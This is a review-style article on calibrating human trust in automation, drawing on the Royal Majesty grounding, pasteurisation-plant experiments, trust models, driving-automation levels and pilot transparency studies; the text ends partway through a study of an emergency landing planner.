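# Trust calibration in automation: how reliability, clear interfaces and experience shape trust in aircraft and cars

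## What it means for trust in a machine to be calibrated

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an automated system and what that system can do. People who trust a system too much stop checking it, and people who trust it too little give up help that would have made them safer or more productive. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined both problems since the 1980s in control rooms, cockpits and, more recently, cars.

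The cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of too much trust. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed its voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, under an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. The NTSB found that the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. Two short codes on the receiver marked the change, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect it.

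The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but this could not reveal the error because they copied the coordinates from the same receiver. An alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate, but both relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they never differed enough to set it off. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working, but no officer deliberately compared the receiver's position with it. Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, but the officer on watch did nothing. The ship ran aground near Nantucket more than 33 hours after the cable failed, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. It said that after three and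 a half years of good service from the GPS, they may have believed a second source of position was unnecessary.

Shoshana Zuboff's field studies of computerised plants, published in 1988, describe the opposite failure, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, presents the mills alongside the ship. The mills are harder to judge because refusing a controller is a mistake only if it would have done better than the operator working by hand, so nobody can call the refusal distrust without knowing how good the controller was.

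### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be another person or a machine that acts on the person's behalf. Someone who can predict exactly what a machine will do, or who loses nothing when it fails, does not need to trust it.

Other scholars define trust differently. In a widely used 1995 definition from organisational research, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, includes the propensity to use the machine despite its unpredictability, and concedes that the field has no agreed definition. Lee and See relate these ideas through a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about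 a system, which come from information and experience, shape an attitude. The attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour of depending on the automation, for example by leaving it engaged or watching it less.

A driver might believe that her car holds its lane, having seen it do so on fifty motorway trips (belief), feel that it will get her home safely (trust), intend to let it steer tonight (intention) and switch it on (reliance). The sequence can break at any point. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may hardly trust a system but leave it running because he has too little attention to do the job himself. The NTSB's word "overreliance" therefore describes what the officers of the Royal Majesty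 did, and we infer their trust from that behaviour.

Some writers would reserve the word "trust" for relationships between people, because a tool that fails has not betrayed anyone. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, accept the distinction but reply that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions. Lee and See's definition applies either way, since it requires only that a person expects help in a risky situation.

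### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration compares a person's trust with the machine's trustworthiness. Sheridan warns that people often confuse trust, which is a property of the user, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the automation that engineers can in principle measure. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is called distrust.

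Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. In a hypothetical example of how resolution differs from calibration, a user expects a decision aid to be right 85% of the time in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Aid is right | User's trust | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% | +25 points | Overtrust |
| B | 80% | 85% | +5 points | Slight overtrust |
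| C | 95% | 85% | −10 points | Distrust |

Resolution here is as poor as it can be, because the aid's capability varies by 35 percentage points while the user's trust stays at 85%. Averaging the three conditions would hide most of the error. The aid is right about 78% of the time overall, so trust of 85% looks only seven points too high, but in condition A it is 25 points too high. Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration either. A second user with trust of 40%, 60% and 75% would register every change in the aid but still trust it 20 points too little each time.

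Miscalibrated trust makes bad reliance decisions more likely but not certain, and how much harm it does depends on how well the user would do without the aid. John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1994 that operators rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Suppose the first user, working alone, is right 75% of the time and knows it. With trust of 85%, the user follows the aid in all three conditions. That is a mistake in condition A, where the user's own judgement is better, but correct in B and C, even though trust is a little too high in B and too low in C. If the user is instead right 90% of the time and knows it, the user ignores the aid in all three conditions, which is a mistake only in C.

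The remaining property is specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity may let the car keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but keep a hand ready to steer, because she knows that the lane-keeping function works poorly when lane markings are worn. High temporal specificity means her trust in both functions drops when snow begins to cover the sensors and recovers when the snow stops.

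The Royal Majesty case is better explained by a lack of temporal specificity. The officers' high opinion of the GPS was roughly correct over three and a half years, but their trust did not fall when the antenna cable came loose. A more accurate estimate of how often GPS receivers fail would have helped them little that night unless it had also made them look for signs that this one had failed.

### Misuse, disuse and the sources of trust

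Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual terms for what people do when their trust in automation is misplaced. Misuse is relying on automation for a task it is not fit for, and disuse is rejecting automation that is fit for the task. They attributed much disuse to false alarms. Their third term, "abuse", describes designers and managers automating a function without proper regard for the people who must work with it. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may begin with a designer's or manager's decision. Lee and See caution that these terms simplify, since automation often has many modes and people rely on it to varying degrees.

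People also differ in the trust they bring to a machine before it has done anything. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed research on trust in automation from 2002 to 2013 and divided trust into three layers. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) applies these layers to driving. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is the trust a person shows at one moment in one setting, such as overtaking in heavy rain. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system, which people gain from manuals, news and acquaintances before they use it, and then from using it.

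Walker and colleagues find the line between situational and learned trust too blurred, since a driver learns about a car in particular situations. They prefer to distinguish the expectations a driver has before the first trip from the calibration that follows. This distinction is more useful for explaining what produces well-placed trust, because only the later calibration can respond to how the system actually behaves.

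People who are disposed to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman sorted people by their scores on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%, although one would expect more complacent people to detect fewer. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

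### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) catalogued thirty ways of doing this in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. The most familiar is the questionnaire. The most frequently cited questionnaire is a checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, with twelve items on qualities such as the system's reliability, its integrity and whether it seems deceptive. It is too long to use except during pauses in the task or at the end, and later work found that it biases answers in a favourable direction. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), many questionnaires also mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about what the person intends to do, which can blur the distinctions drawn above.

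A single rating takes seconds, so an experimenter can ask for it dozens of times during a task. Some experimenters ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last prompt. Short ratings capture changes that a questionnaire at the end would miss, but are somewhat less reliable. Timing also matters with longer questionnaires. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) measured trust before and after each drive, and found slight declines that one measurement per session would not have shown.

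Other measures count how often people leave the automation in charge, take over from it or double-check its work. Kohn and colleagues advise interpreting this behaviour with caution, because busy operators may rely on a system when they have no alternative, and idle ones may check it because they are bored. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) notes that ratings and behaviour agree in some experiments but not in others. Gaze provides a more continuous measure of behaviour. In work by Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues on automated driving, people who reported more trust looked up to monitor the automation less often.

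Many driving experiments now combine these methods. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) took trust ratings from 40 people, counted how often they switched the automation off and tracked their eyes. Mean trust was 5.72 in a low-risk drive and 3.77 in a high-risk one, a large difference which shows that trust responded to risk. These ratings do not establish whether the drivers trusted the car too much or too little, because a score of 5.72 does not correspond to a fixed share of situations that a car can handle. The same score would be too high for a poor system and too low for an excellent one.

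The problem also affects studies meant to measure calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues selected 96 of more than 1,000 papers because they compared trust with some defined or manipulated capability. Only two of the 96 came from medicine, because many health papers tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. The most common test in the selected papers was whether people rated a more reliable system above a less reliable one. People can pass that test and still badly misjudge how reliable each system is. In the illustration above, a user whose trust rose from 85% in condition A to 90% in condition C would pass but still overrate the worse aid by 25 points.

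Correlating trust with reliability across several levels is better because it measures how closely the two move together, but a user may still react too strongly or too weakly to each change. A third method compares what people do with the best choice available to them. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Theodore Jensen and others in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand images over to an automated aid. The experimenters knew the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, so they could define an ideal number of images to hand over. Handing over 18 would count as overtrust and 10 as distrust. This method is the most direct, but it infers trust from reliance, so a participant who only wanted less work would appear to trust the aid too much. None of the 96 papers reported a field study.

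### Levels of driving automation

In cars, appropriate reliance depends on who is supposed to be driving. SAE International sorts systems into six levels. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as emergency braking. Level 1 controls either speed or steering, and Level 2 controls both, while the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must resume control when the car issues a take-over request. Level 4 needs no driver within set places and conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere a trained person could drive. Looking at a phone for a long time is therefore misuse at Level 2 but ordinary use at Level 3, so researchers must know the level to interpret eye-tracking records. Walker and colleagues expect overtrust to be the greater danger at the lower levels and distrust to be the main problem, though a less serious one, at the highest levels.

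### Four views of what calibrates trust

Researchers and designers hold four main views of how trust comes to match a system's capability. Some think people's trust settles near the reliability they observe. Others think the interface matters most, and that it should let people see how well the system is performing, how it works and what its designers built it for. A third group relies on training and on experience of the system's limits as well as its successes. A fourth group doubts that anyone can adjust trust precisely enough, and would manage behaviour directly through procedures, monitoring and restrictions on use.

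The grounding of the Royal Majesty provides evidence that reliability, interfaces and experience all shape trust. The ship's GPS had a long record of working well, and its status codes came with no loud alarm. The cruise line had not trained its officers adequately in the automated bridge, and no effective procedure made them compare the GPS with a second source.

The views differ when failures are rare. If trust follows the system's record, years of faultless service will raise it, and it is unclear what would lower it in time for the first serious fault. Advocates of better displays have a solution, provided that the displays reduce trust when capability drops and do not merely make the system more appealing. Training has to prepare people for events that most of them will never face. Rules could keep people's conduct safe while their trust remains wrong, if they keep following the rules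 after years in which the precaution seemed pointless. Aviation has used all four remedies for longer than driving has, and many people read its history as showing that better sensors and standard interfaces raised pilots' trust. We need evidence from cockpits and roads to tell whether they did, and whether the same measures would work for drivers, who have no airline to train them or enforce procedures.

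## The view that trust follows observed reliability

The simplest of the four views is that people trust a machine according to how well they have seen it perform. Few users can inspect a machine's design or read its test results, so its record is usually the best evidence they have. If they weigh that evidence sensibly, their trust will rise while the machine works, fall when it fails and settle near a level that matches its reliability. A designer who accepts this view can concentrate on making the machine reliable and expect users' trust to adjust with experience.

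The best support for this view comes from experiments in which researchers introduced faults of a known size into an automatic controller and recorded how far operators' trust fell. Several of the most influential used the same task, operating a simulated pasteurisation plant.

### Faults in a simulated dairy

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) had engineering students run a simulated dairy plant. Jieun Lee repeated the work with a reprogrammed plant in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In Lee's version, raw milk flowed from a main vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C went on to the output vat, hotter milk burned and was wasted, and cooler milk returned to the main vat. Operators tried to pasteurise as much milk as they could without letting the main vat run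 empty.

They adjusted the heater by hand throughout, but they could either type in a pumping rate themselves or let an automatic controller match the pump to the flow of incoming milk. The experimenters measured reliance by the time participants spent in automatic mode. To measure trust, they asked participants after each run to rate how far they trusted the pump overall and to rate particular qualities, such as whether it performed its function properly. The experimenters could make the pump deliver the wrong rate, make its display show the wrong rate, or do both. In Lee's version, the rate was either always 10% too high or wrong by an amount that changed at random.

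Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. That reaction can be reasonable, because a harmless error may be a sign of more serious ones to come. But it means that trust did not depend only on results. If one controller visibly missed its targets, operators could trust it less than another that helped to produce the same amount of milk.

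Operators who lost trust in one function of a component also trusted its other function less, but their trust in a separate component did not change. Their trust was therefore somewhat function-specific, though they distinguished between machines better than between the functions of one machine.

Trust was also linked to behaviour. Operators used automation when they trusted it, did the job by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, found a similar but weaker link between trust and how operators divided tasks with a human partner.

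### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how quickly trust responds to a fault and how long the effect lasts. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). In 1992, Lee and Moray published an equation that estimates trust on one trial as a weighted sum of five quantities, plus random variation. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapts the equation to pilots, reproduces the weights.

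| Quantity | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trust on the previous trial | 1 to 10 | +0.570 |
| Performance on this trial | 0 to 100% | +0.062 |
| Performance on the previous trial | 0 to 100% | −0.013 |
| Fault on this trial | Codes 1 to 4 | −0.740 |
| Fault on the previous trial | Codes 1 to 4 | +0.296 |

The first term makes trust depend partly on its level in the previous trial. If something pushes trust below its usual level, 57% of the gap remains on the next trial. Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of its input, and a rise of ten percentage points adds about 0.6 to trust on the same trial. The fault codes represent controller errors that averaged 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of the value the operator had set, and each step up the scale lowers trust by 0.74 points.

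The two remaining terms are corrections, so their signs are the opposite of what one might expect. Trust on the previous trial already includes the loss of trust from the earlier fault, and carrying over 57% of it would overstate how long that loss lasted. The positive weight of 0.296 on the earlier fault removes part of the loss and does not mean that the fault raised trust. The small negative weight on previous performance makes the same kind of correction for an earlier rise or fall in output.

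Suppose the plant normally runs at 80% performance without faults (an illustrative figure). With the published coefficients, trust settles at 9.1. A 30% fault, coded as 3, then occurs for one trial without reducing output. Trust falls by 3 × 0.740, or 2.2 points, to 6.9. On the next trial, with the fault gone, inertia alone would leave trust 1.3 points below normal, but the previous-fault term adds back 0.9, so trust is only 0.4 points below normal. After that, the gap shrinks to 57% of its previous size with each trial.

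The table also shows two other cases. In the first, the same brief fault also cuts performance to 60% for one trial. In the second, the fault cuts performance to 60% and continues, but the operator learns to work around it and restores performance to 80% from the second trial onward.

| Trial | Brief fault, output unharmed | Brief fault, output falls | Continuing fault, output restored |
|---|---|---|---|
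| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 (fault begins) | 6.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.0 |

In this example, the fault itself reduces trust more than the lost output does, which is consistent with Muir and Moray's finding about harmless errors. Trust also recovers slightly in the last column while the fault continues. Lee and Moray found that operators regained some trust in a controller that was still faulty, and the equation can reproduce this if performance improves.

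The equation is good evidence that trust responds to a machine's record, but weaker evidence that it changes by the right amount. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding the trial before last did not improve the fit, so operators seem to have judged the controller by very recent events, giving earlier ones less and less weight. Someone who judges this way reacts quickly to a persistent fault but is poor at remembering a rare one. If the controller failed once in every twenty trials, trust during most of the other nineteen would be almost as high as if it never failed.

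Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that there is no stated reason why trust should be a simple sum of these quantities, and that the equation applies only where performance and faults are defined and measured in the same way. The equation has no upper limit, so when performance is above about 88% and there are no faults, it predicts trust above 10, the top of the scale. The data contain no fault larger than 35%. When Raeth and Reising needed a value for total failure, they assigned it code 5, which would make total failure only a quarter more damaging to trust than a 35% error. They acknowledge that no experimental data support that extension.

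Another difficulty is that the performance term measures what the operator and the controller achieved together, so an operator who handles the plant badly can end up trusting the controller less. A person judging a machine from joint results has to work out how much each contributed, and the equation doesn't describe how people do that.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Reliance also depends on how much operators trust themselves. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reported four experiments with the pasteurisation plant. In the first, both brief and lasting faults affected trust over several trials. In the second, operators rated their trust in three automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted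 for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers.

Those figures are high for research on human behaviour, but they do not reflect trust alone. The individual biases measure how far each person leaned towards automatic or manual control regardless of what happened in the plant, and in the third experiment they matched people's general attitudes to automation. Some of the explained variance therefore comes from differences between people, which a record of the machine's successes and failures would not predict. The model still described operators' behaviour in the third experiment, when they met different faults, so the close fit is less likely to be an accident of one data set.

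Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the comparison into a model of how operators decide. The model starts with a belief about how capable the automation is and another about how capable the operator is at manual control. Trust moves towards the first belief and self-confidence towards the second. In the version they fitted to data, each covers half the remaining distance at every step, with some random variation. Preference for automation is then a subtraction:

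Preference = trust − self-confidence

Operators switch to manual control only when their preference for automation (trust minus self-confidence) falls below a negative threshold, and back to automation only when it rises above the matching positive threshold. Gao and Lee set these thresholds at −0.27 and 0.27. An operator who is using the automation and has a self-confidence of 0.60 therefore keeps it on until her trust drops below 0.33. Once she has taken over, she returns to automation only when her trust rises above 0.87. Between these two levels she stays in whichever mode she is already using, so at a trust of 0.50 she could be relying on the automation completely or not at all. This may be one reason why trust ratings and behaviour disagree in some experiments.

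Gao and Lee compared simulated operators with 24 people who had run a juice plant. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how automation use was distributed. They tuned some of the settings to the same data, so the fit shows that the model can describe the behaviour, not that it could have predicted it. In the condition where they varied the settings one at a time, removing the threshold cut the fit from 79% to 6%, because real operators tended to stay in one mode for a whole trial while simulated operators without a threshold kept switching. Removing the inertia of trust and self-confidence cut the fit only to 77%, so people's reluctance to change what they were doing explained far more of their reliance than any slowness in their trust.

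Gao and Lee's model cannot settle whether experience calibrates trust, because they assumed that it does. They chose an equation in which preference approaches the true difference between automatic and manual capability, given enough time and information. However, they identified a case in which the operator stops getting information. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not act on what it shows, but someone who sorts copies by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's automatic sorter. If an operator stops using an automatic controller that she can observe only while using it, she will not see that an engineer has repaired it. In the model, her belief about the controller then drifts back towards her initial belief.

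### What failed to replicate

Muir and Moray had also tried to establish what trust consists of at each stage of getting to know a machine. Muir drew on research on long-term relationships between people and expected trust to depend first on predictability (the machine behaves consistently from moment to moment), then on dependability (people can count on it to do its job), and finally on faith that it will cope with situations it has not yet met. The experiment produced the reverse order, with faith first and predictability last. Many later writers cited this result, which implied that people start with faith in a machine and only afterwards look at the evidence.

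Jieun Lee repeated the experiment twice in Japan and published the first replication with colleagues in 2021. The second used engineering students to match the original participants more closely.

| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the analysis | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Best predictor of overall trust as experience grew | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith after the last training session |
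| Competence or responsibility as the better predictor | Competence | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Errors that lowered overall trust | Pump and display | Display only | Display only |
| Time in automatic mode | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation between trust and automation use | High | 0.31 | 0.09, not significant |

*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that reproduced neither the order of stages Muir expected nor the one she and Moray observed. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at the start, and predictability and faith became important later. This paper and the thesis are not fully independent tests, because Jieun Lee is an author of both and the thesis draws part of its second analysis from the work with Long.

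Replacing the old law with a new one would be rash. Dependability was measured by asking operators how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which is very close to asking how far they trusted it. Answers to such similar questions will agree whatever the components of trust are. The samples were also very small for an analysis that has to separate three related qualities.

The result for competence is less damaging than the earlier failure because the questions about competence and responsibility overlapped. Those on competence covered whether the pump performed its function properly and produced the flow rates requested, while those on responsibility covered whether it did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume in the system. Both concerned how well the pump did its work, and answers to them correlated at 0.79 in the first replication. The results still support the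 central claim that people who think a machine performs well also trust it more, although the better predictor was responsibility rather than competence.

The results for the pump's errors fit this view less well. A pump that delivered 10% more than the operator requested did not significantly reduce overall trust in either replication, although it reduced scores on the task. A display that varied at random did reduce trust, from an average of 83 to 75 out of 100 in the first replication. The samples may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the pump's errors, since average trust in the first replication was about four points lower when the pump had a constant error. The errors may also have been harder to see than in the original plant, where the display showed a pumping rate of 80 litres per second. The replications used 20, so the same percentage error was a quarter of the size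 on the screen. In interviews after the first replication, nine of the twelve participants said they had noticed errors, but they could not tell whether the pump or its display was at fault.

That uncertainty could also explain why distrust spreads. In the second replication, a variable display lowered trust in the pump's control as well as in the display, and a constant control error lowered trust in the display. Muir and Moray had described distrust spreading in the same way within a component. An operator who sees a strange number and cannot tell whether the display or the control produced it has good reason to doubt both.

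The link between trust and reliance weakened too. Jieun Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s, which might explain why the Japanese students left the pump in automatic mode for longer. The studies also differed in country, training and payment (only Muir and Moray offered a bonus), so the cause is uncertain. In the second replication, operators used automation 31% of the time when they trusted the pump more than themselves and 25% when they trusted themselves more. This small difference is in the direction that Gao and Lee's model predicts.

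### Army aviators and automation that was right 70% or 90% of the time

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied trust in automation among 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four computer trials of about five minutes, monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time. Automation was available for every task, and the researchers set its reliability to 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two.

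The aviators used the automation at similar rates in both conditions. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left it on. Their use depended much more on the task. They switched the automation on without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. When the system prompted them to use it, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high.

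If trust simply followed observed reliability, people should use automation less when it fails three times as often. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels of reliability good enough when they had four tasks to manage, and they note that larger differences in reliability have changed behaviour in earlier studies. Gao and Lee's model supports this explanation, because an overloaded aviator who expects to do a task worse than either version of the automation would prefer the automation in both conditions. Task scores rose by about one point for each increase of ten percentage points in use of the automation.

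The aviators may also have had too little chance to notice the difference in reliability. The researchers varied it partly by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, and such lapses are easy to miss in a five-minute trial with three other tasks to watch. They analysed the effect of reliability on use, so the study does not show whether the aviators trusted the less reliable version less. With 17 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect. The study is strong evidence against using trust ratings to predict what busy professionals will do, but only weak evidence against the claim that trust follows observed performance.

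### What a record of performance leaves out

In all these experiments, operators saw faults, usually within hours of first using the machine. Outside the laboratory, trust affects how much people observe. In John Lee's fourth experiment, as in Muir and Moray's work, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. A long run of good performance therefore raises trust and reduces the checking that would reveal a change. People who reject a machine may see nothing of its later performance. Observation corrects trust least when trust is most mistaken, and best when trust is moderate, because people then use the machine but still watch it.

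The Royal Majesty is the most severe example of the first problem. In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault lowers trust because the operator experiences it, but the ship's officers experienced no fault or drop in performance until the ship ran aground. Their trust closely followed the reliability they observed, but the system's actual reliability had changed.

Trust also depends on which errors a machine makes, not just how many. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work by Poornima Madhavan and others showing that automation loses more trust when it fails on easy tasks than when it fails on hard ones. One likely reason is that people know the answer to an easy problem, so they notice when the machine gets it wrong, while a mistake on a hard problem may go unnoticed. This fits the view that trust follows observed reliability. Another reason, which goes beyond counting failures, is that users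 may judge a machine as they would a person, who probably can't do difficult sums if they can't do simple ones. This reasoning can mislead them, because a machine may excel at tasks people find very hard even if it is weak at ones they find trivial.

Suppose two aids each examine 50 easy images and 50 hard ones, and each makes ten mistakes. The first makes all its mistakes on easy images and the second makes all of them on hard ones. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first is likely to lose more trust. Suppose also that a user working alone would get 49 of the easy images and 25 of the hard ones right. With the second aid, the user does best by always following it, and gets 90 right. With the first, the user could judge the easy images alone, follow the aid on the hard ones and get 99 right. The aid that seems less trustworthy is therefore more useful, but only to someone who knows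 where it fails, which its overall success rate doesn't show.

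## The view that trust follows what people can see and understand

On the second view of calibration, users can allow for a machine's weak spots only if the interface reveals them. People rarely observe automation directly. They see a display, hear an alarm or read a message, so reliability can shape their trust only as far as the interface reveals it.

Jieun Lee's replications with the simulated dairy fit this view better than they fit the first view, because errors in the display significantly lowered overall trust and errors in the pump did not.

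Stronger evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. The questions were hard to check unaided. In a trial run, people choosing between two options got only 47% right.

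Supporters of the first view can accept this result, because feedback is one way to observe a system's record. But feedback comes after a failure, which is too late if the first serious failure is a crash. To prevent that crash, the interface has to give people a reason to doubt the system beforehand.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether they intended it to be used this way.

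Suppose a lane-keeping system steers by a camera's view of the painted lines, and its maker designed it for motorways. A driver who knows only its performance knows that it has held the lane on fifty trips. A driver who understands its process can predict trouble where the paint has worn away, even without having seen the system fail there. A driver who knows its purpose will hesitate to use it on a country lane, even without knowing how it steers.

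The three kinds correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. Benevolence is the hardest to apply to a machine, which has no goodwill. Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, but these can support an operator's trust only if someone has communicated them. They also expect trust to be sturdier when it has more than one basis, because a single failure then contradicts only part of what the person believes.

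There is some evidence that people distinguish between the three. When John Lee and Neville Moray asked operators for separate ratings in 1992, changes in the plant's output most affected the rating of performance, and the presence of a fault most affected the rating of process.

The distinction could also explain Muir and Moray's puzzling finding that faith came first. Their operators had read what the pump was for before they saw it run, so its purpose was their only basis for trust. Lee and See conclude that trust follows no fixed sequence and depends on the information available at the time. This could account for later failures to reproduce the order, but it could also account for almost any other order, so it can be properly tested only where experimenters control what operators learn and when.

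### Three routes from information to trust

The same information can affect trust in different ways. People can reason about it analytically by working out how the machine operates, estimating how likely it is to fail and weighing the consequences. This takes time and attention that a busy operator may not have.

The analogical route is quicker. People judge a machine by its category or reputation and trust it accordingly. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to a warning, but James Bliss and colleagues counteracted this effect without improving the alarm, by using gossip that understated its false alarm rate.

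The third route is affective, which means it works through feeling. Shoshana Zuboff interviewed an operator who had judged a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. When computerisation took him away from these cues, he first noticed the loss of information as unease. Lee and See give this route the most weight, because feelings influence which information people attend to and how they interpret it, more than reasoning influences feelings.

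If they are right, the form of a display matters as well as its content. In one experiment they describe, the brightness of a signal indicated how reliable its source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. But form can also mislead people. More realistic images made people rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when its advice came with detailed pictures, although neither the realism nor the detail made the advice any better.

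Lee and See therefore tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also raise the possibility that a simpler, less capable machine could sometimes produce better results than a more capable one that nobody understands, but they do not say when.

### How trust and reliance feed each other

Lee and See connect these elements in a loop. The operator forms beliefs about the automation from information on the display, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust combines with workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching the system on to produce an intention to rely on the automation, which the operator acts on if time and circumstances permit. The automation then acts, and the display shows the result, which gives the operator new information about the automation.

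Operators can correct their trust in automation only while they keep receiving information about it. Gao and Lee point out that an operator who has stopped using a controller may be unable to see that an engineer has repaired it. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in experiments where reliability improved.

Small initial differences in trust can grow. Two operators may have almost the same opinion of a new controller, but one is just willing to try it and the other is just unwilling. The first sees it work and trusts it more, while the second gets no evidence of how it performs and may trust it less. Months later, they may disagree sharply about the same controller.

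The loop can also fail when operators trust the automation so much that they stop checking it and miss occasional faults. Better reliability alone does not solve either problem. A better display might, by showing operators who work by hand what the controller would have done, or by marking faults clearly enough that operators who have stopped checking still notice them.

### Airline pilots and an emergency landing planner

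Researchers used NASA's Emergency Landing Planner to test these ideas on professionals. The planner recommends an airport, runway and route to a crew that has to divert. In an earlier simulator study, many pilots had preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather, and those who chose badly for this reason tended to crash. The researchers thought the pilots might have chosen differently if the display had shown the risks more clearly.

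*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) gave 12 commercial pilots six diversion scenarios on slides, two at each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, pilots saw the planner's options in random order with the weather, runway and airport details. The middle level added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt. The highest level added reasons, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing. In the terms above, the estimate concerns expected performance and the reasons concern process.

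Trust rose with each level, but only the difference between the lowest and the highest was statistically significant. All 12 pilots preferred having the reasons, and their ratings of each diversion's safety moved closer to the planner's.

The second experiment, reported by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, was more realistic. Twelve airline pilots at a simulated ground station had to find diversions for six aircraft at a time under time pressure. The planner, now part of a larger system, made one recommendation for each aircraft, with the same three levels of explanation. The best option had at least an 80% chance of a successful first landing for half the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the other half.

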